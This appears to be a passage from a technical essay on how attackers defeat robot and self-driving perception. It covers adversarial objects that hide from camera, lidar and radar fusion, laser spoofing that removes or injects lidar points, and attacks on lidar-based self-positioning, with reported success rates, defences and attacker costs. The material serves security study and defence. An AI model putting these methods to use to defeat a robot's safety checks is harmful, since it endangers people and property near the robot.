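A lidar has a shorter range on dark surfaces. The strength of the echo from a matt surface is proportional to its reflectance ρ, the share of light it sends back, and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The lidar's maximum range therefore grows with $\sqrt{\rho}$. A lidar that can register a white wall with a reflectance of 80% at up to 40 metres can register a dark wall with a reflectance of 5% only up to 10 metres. The shorter range matters a great deal on a road but little in a kitchen. Gloss is a bigger problem indoors, for example on a laptop screen, which is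 both dark and glossy.

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses with household objects. However, a clear or mirrored cover over the laptop would hide the keyboard from the lidar only at some angles, and it would also change what the cameras see. An ultrasonic sensor, which times echoes of sound, detects glass and could pick up some of what the lidar misses.

### Safety-rated laser scanners

Driverless warehouse vehicles already depend on safety-rated laser scanners that detect objects without classifying them. The scanners sweep a horizontal plane a short distance above the floor. An engineer defines a protective field in that plane, and the vehicle stops if any sufficiently large object is inside the field. A scanner also signals a stop if it detects a fault in itself.

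The international standard for these scanners, IEC 61496-3, requires them to detect matt test pieces that reflect as little as 1.8% of the light, about as much as black velvet. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, specifies test bodies that represent an upright leg and a person lying down. It generally requires the function that detects people to reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous hardware failure is expected per million hours.

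No vision-language model comes with a guarantee comparable to the lidar's, but the lidar's guarantee is narrow. It covers only objects above a minimum size in one plane, so a vehicle can still hit a tabletop that projects above that plane. It covers random faults and ordinary light interference, but not a deliberate laser attack. It also covers only collisions, and the kitchen robot endangers the laptop without touching it.

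A protective field around a household robot arm also needs an exception for the object that the robot is about to grasp. An arm that had to stop for anything within half a metre could never pick up a cup. Choosing which object to exempt usually requires a camera and a model.

### Objects that deceive several sensors at once

Cao and colleagues tested whether a single object could defeat *sensor fusion*, which combines data from several kinds of sensor. Engineers often expect fusion to protect against attacks, because an attacker would have to deceive every sensor at the same moment. The team slightly deformed the surfaces of ordinary road objects, such as a traffic cone, until neither the camera's detector nor the lidar's detector reported them. The attacker had full access to both detectors.

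The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time in 100 recorded driving scenes for each type of object. It succeeded every time with the cone, whose surface points were moved by about 3.3 centimetres on average. Random deformations of similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so the effect came from the learned detectors and not from the damage to the shape. Objects prepared for one combination of detectors also fooled other combinations about 75% of the time on average.

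Physical tests support the digital ones. A car drove around a printed, full-size version of the cube, and its lidar system detected the cube in only one of 108 scans. Cao and colleagues then lost access to the car, so they tested the camera and lidar together on a miniature road, where neither detected the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car driven by Baidu's Apollo system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. Cao and colleagues did not test a complete system on a real car.

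The lidar's pulses still bounced off a solid object of nearly the original size, so the measurement was sound, but the detectors failed to recognise the object. A rule that checked only whether something occupied the space would very probably have caught it. Cao and colleagues argue that a separate emergency brake would not be reliable enough, citing a study in which such brakes in popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time. But those brakes have to work at driving speed, so the figure is a poor guide for a slow robot.

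Filters and retraining only partly protected the detectors. The best of four filters reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without lowering detection of normal objects, and retraining one of the camera detectors on altered objects reduced it to 69%. Cao and colleagues warn that an attacker who prepares for such filters can bypass them.

Adding radar did not stop a similar attack. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) placed two small objects near a parked car to hide it from an approaching car that had a lidar, a camera and a radar. They used a union rule, counting the parked car as detected if any of the three systems reported it. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each system detected the parked car. The last two rows come from simulated attacks on a public driving dataset.

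| Test | Lidar | Camera | Radar | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, no attack | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Real cars, attack on all three | 4 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Dataset, older attack on camera and lidar | 51 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Dataset, attack on all three | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The older attack in the third row failed completely because the radar still detected the car. A different kind of sensor therefore stops an attacker who has not prepared for it. Once Zhu and colleagues prepared for all three sensors, even the union rule detected the car in only 10% of frames. The separate failure rates were 96%, 93% and 100%, so all three sensors had to fail together in between 89% and 93% of frames, however the failures overlapped.

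The three systems failed for different reasons. The camera and lidar used learned detectors, while the radar used a conventional rule, with no learning, that reports an echo if it exceeds a threshold calculated from the background noise. The objects changed the radar's measurement by deflecting enough of the radio signal to push the echo below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would make the attack harder but would cause more false alarms.

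A rule that stops the car whenever raw lidar points show something in its path would probably still have worked, because the parked car and the added objects reflected laser pulses and the learned detector misread the resulting points. But the rule would have had to act at driving distances, where it is least practical. The detector never found the parked car beyond 15 metres, and found it in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Apollo's tracking software treats such sporadic detections as false alarms, and its planner drove into the parked car when Zhu and colleagues fed it the recorded results. After the detectors were retrained to depend less on the locations that the attack exploits, the attack still succeeded about 50% of the time.

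### Fusion that depends on one sensor

An attacker doesn't always need to deceive every sensor, because many fusion systems rely mainly on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) degraded only the camera images or only the radar points of five systems. In one depth-estimation system, heavy blur on the camera image raised the average error more than fivefold, while the worst radar distortion raised it by 13%.

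For the two systems that detect objects, the strongest camera attacks cut the standard accuracy score by about a quarter, and the strongest radar distortions cut it by no more than 8%. The camera figure may understate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera, one of six on the car. Both systems levelled off at about 75% of their normal score under nearly every strong attack, and that remaining score may have come mostly from the five untouched cameras. The attacks were blurs and lens distortions, so the results show that the systems depend on the camera, but not how much damage an optimised image could do.

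Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the way such systems filter radar data. The camera commonly proposes objects, and the system keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses an object, the system may discard the radar points that would have revealed it. The household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu attacked had a similar flaw, because its rule for combining answers discarded the one from DETIC, the detector that probably could not read the sticker.

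Adding lidar does not necessarily protect a robot from adversarial images. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) uses an adversarial patch that affects only the camera to attack models that combine camera and lidar. Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each sensor influenced seven fusion systems. One camera-radar system depended almost entirely on radar, and in one camera-lidar system, lidar accounted for 81% of the influence. A system that combined the finished detections of all three sensors relied on them fairly evenly, at 37% for lidar, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar.

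An attack through the camera alone doesn't change the lidar and radar measurements. A rule that checks those raw measurements for occupied space would catch an object hidden by the attack, provided that the rule could stop the robot directly. If its result were just another input to a fusion model, the model could ignore it.

### Lasers aimed at the lidar

A raw occupancy rule depends on accurate measurements, which *lidar spoofing* can corrupt. In a spoofing attack, someone aims a laser at the sensor so that it records false echoes or loses real ones. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports a reduced-scale experiment in which the attack removed every point of a traffic cone at 2, 3 and 4 metres, which are typical distances in a kitchen. That failure did not involve a detector, and the rule above would have let the robot drive into the cone.

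In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended removal attacks to moving cars at long range, including cars with recent lidars designed to recognise their own pulses. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) used the removal rates from that work to simulate attacks on recorded drives and tested nine lidar-based detectors. When the simulated laser removed all points in a 20-degree sector, the detectors missed the target in 94% to 100% of cases. The one detector that also used camera images missed it every time. These percentages include only frames in which the simulated attack took effect, so the rates on a real road would be lower.

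With wider sectors, the laser removed only about 90% of the points, and the detectors missed the target in 50% to 77% of cases. A raw rule with a low *k* might have done better there, because it needs only a few echoes and does not have to recognise a car.

Injection attacks create phantom objects in lidar scans. They succeeded in up to 54% of cases, and the detectors that scored best on ordinary data tended to be the easiest to fool. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is due to a common training technique that pastes extra objects into scans, which may make detectors more likely to accept implausible ones. A rule applied directly to the raw lidar points would also be triggered by the phantom. An indoor robot would then stop unnecessarily, which is usually a nuisance, but a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash.

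Zhang and colleagues added a module that stores which space was previously occupied and compares it with the current scan. The module lowered the success rate of removal attacks by at most about five percentage points, and by almost nothing when all points in the sector were gone. It also raised the success rate of most injection attacks.

A fixed rule could use the missing echoes. In a room with walls, almost every beam should return, whereas on a road many beams point at the sky or into the distance and return nothing. A whole sector without echoes is therefore suspicious indoors, and the robot could treat it as occupied. It could also keep a known object on its map until a beam passes through the object's position and returns from behind it. Glass, mirrors and an attacker who fakes a plausible wall would still defeat these rules, but attacks would be much harder.

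Two lidars in different places would help against laser spoofing. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that hardware limits allow a spoofer to reach only one lidar, while one deceptive object may fool the detectors of several. If the robot treats a space as occupied whenever either lidar's raw data shows something there, the second lidar would still register the obstacle. The assumption is reasonable for a single spoofing device, but an attacker could use two.

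Some attacks corrupt a robot's estimate of its own position. Many robots estimate their movement by matching each lidar scan to the previous one. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first long-distance, real-world attack on the self-positioning of a lidar-equipped robot. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject moving false walls so that the attack also works in places with many geometric features, such as cities and indoor spaces. The false points corrupt the geometric matching itself, which uses no learned detector.

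For a mobile kitchen robot, a position error of 30 centimetres could shift the column that protects the laptop to the empty counter beside it, even if the list of constraints is correct and the safety filter works as designed. A raw occupancy rule would not detect the error, since nothing is about to collide. A robot arm bolted to the counter does not have this problem.

Nagata and colleagues also propose a defence that needs no learned model. Their software compares the motion calculated from the lidar with the motion measured by inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation. The attacker's laser cannot reach these sensors. If the two measurements differ in direction and speed by more than a threshold, the robot discards the lidar position and uses the inertial estimate until the attack ends. They report that the software detects the errors with over 90% accuracy. Inertial estimates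 drift over time, so the defence works best against short attacks.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes recovering the real scene from the full signal the lidar receives, because the finished point cloud no longer contains enough information. According to Nagata and colleagues, most commercial lidars don't give access to that signal, so few robot owners could use such a method today.

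### What these attacks cost, and what carries over indoors

All of these attacks demand more of the attacker than a false label does.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | What the attacker has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label or sticky note | which objects the robot has to recognise | paper, a pen and a moment in the room |
| One object against camera and lidar | the details of both detectors | a computed shape, accurate fabrication and a place in the robot's path |
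| Objects against camera, lidar and radar | the details of all three systems and the scene | computed objects and precise placement |
| Laser spoofing | the lidar model and where the robot will be | special laser equipment with a clear line of sight |

The knowledge in the second row is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because an object that fools one detector often fools others, and some driving software is public. Making the object precisely and placing it precisely are real obstacles. In a home, an attacker using a laser also has to put it inside the room or aim it through a window, and someone may find the device.

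The attacker has to do this work only if an easier attack fails. Under an ordinary lidar check, a note that labels the laptop as something else takes almost no effort and contradicts no measurement. Under the bare-counter rule, the note stops working, so the attacker has to hide the laptop from the lidar or interfere with the exceptions. A sensor therefore makes an attack much harder when the rule depends only on what the sensor measures, but hardly any harder when the rule still needs the vision model to identify the object.

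Almost all the evidence comes from cars. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) covers robots in general, but the attacks on sensor fusion it lists used driving datasets. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars. They excluded household and industrial robots because their sensors and software are often different and simpler. Few of the 48 studies attacked fusion, and Khan and colleagues found no defences that take account of consistency between sensors.

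A laser can make an indoor lidar lose echoes, just as it can with a car's, and a learned detector can overlook a solid object in a kitchen as well as on a road. The success rates for cars do not carry over to indoor robots, because they depend on particular detectors, distances and speeds. An indoor robot has advantages over a car, including short stopping distances, walls that return nearly every beam, and the option of standing still. But it also has to deal with problems that a car rarely meets, such as drinking glasses, thin objects, and the need to touch things on purpose.
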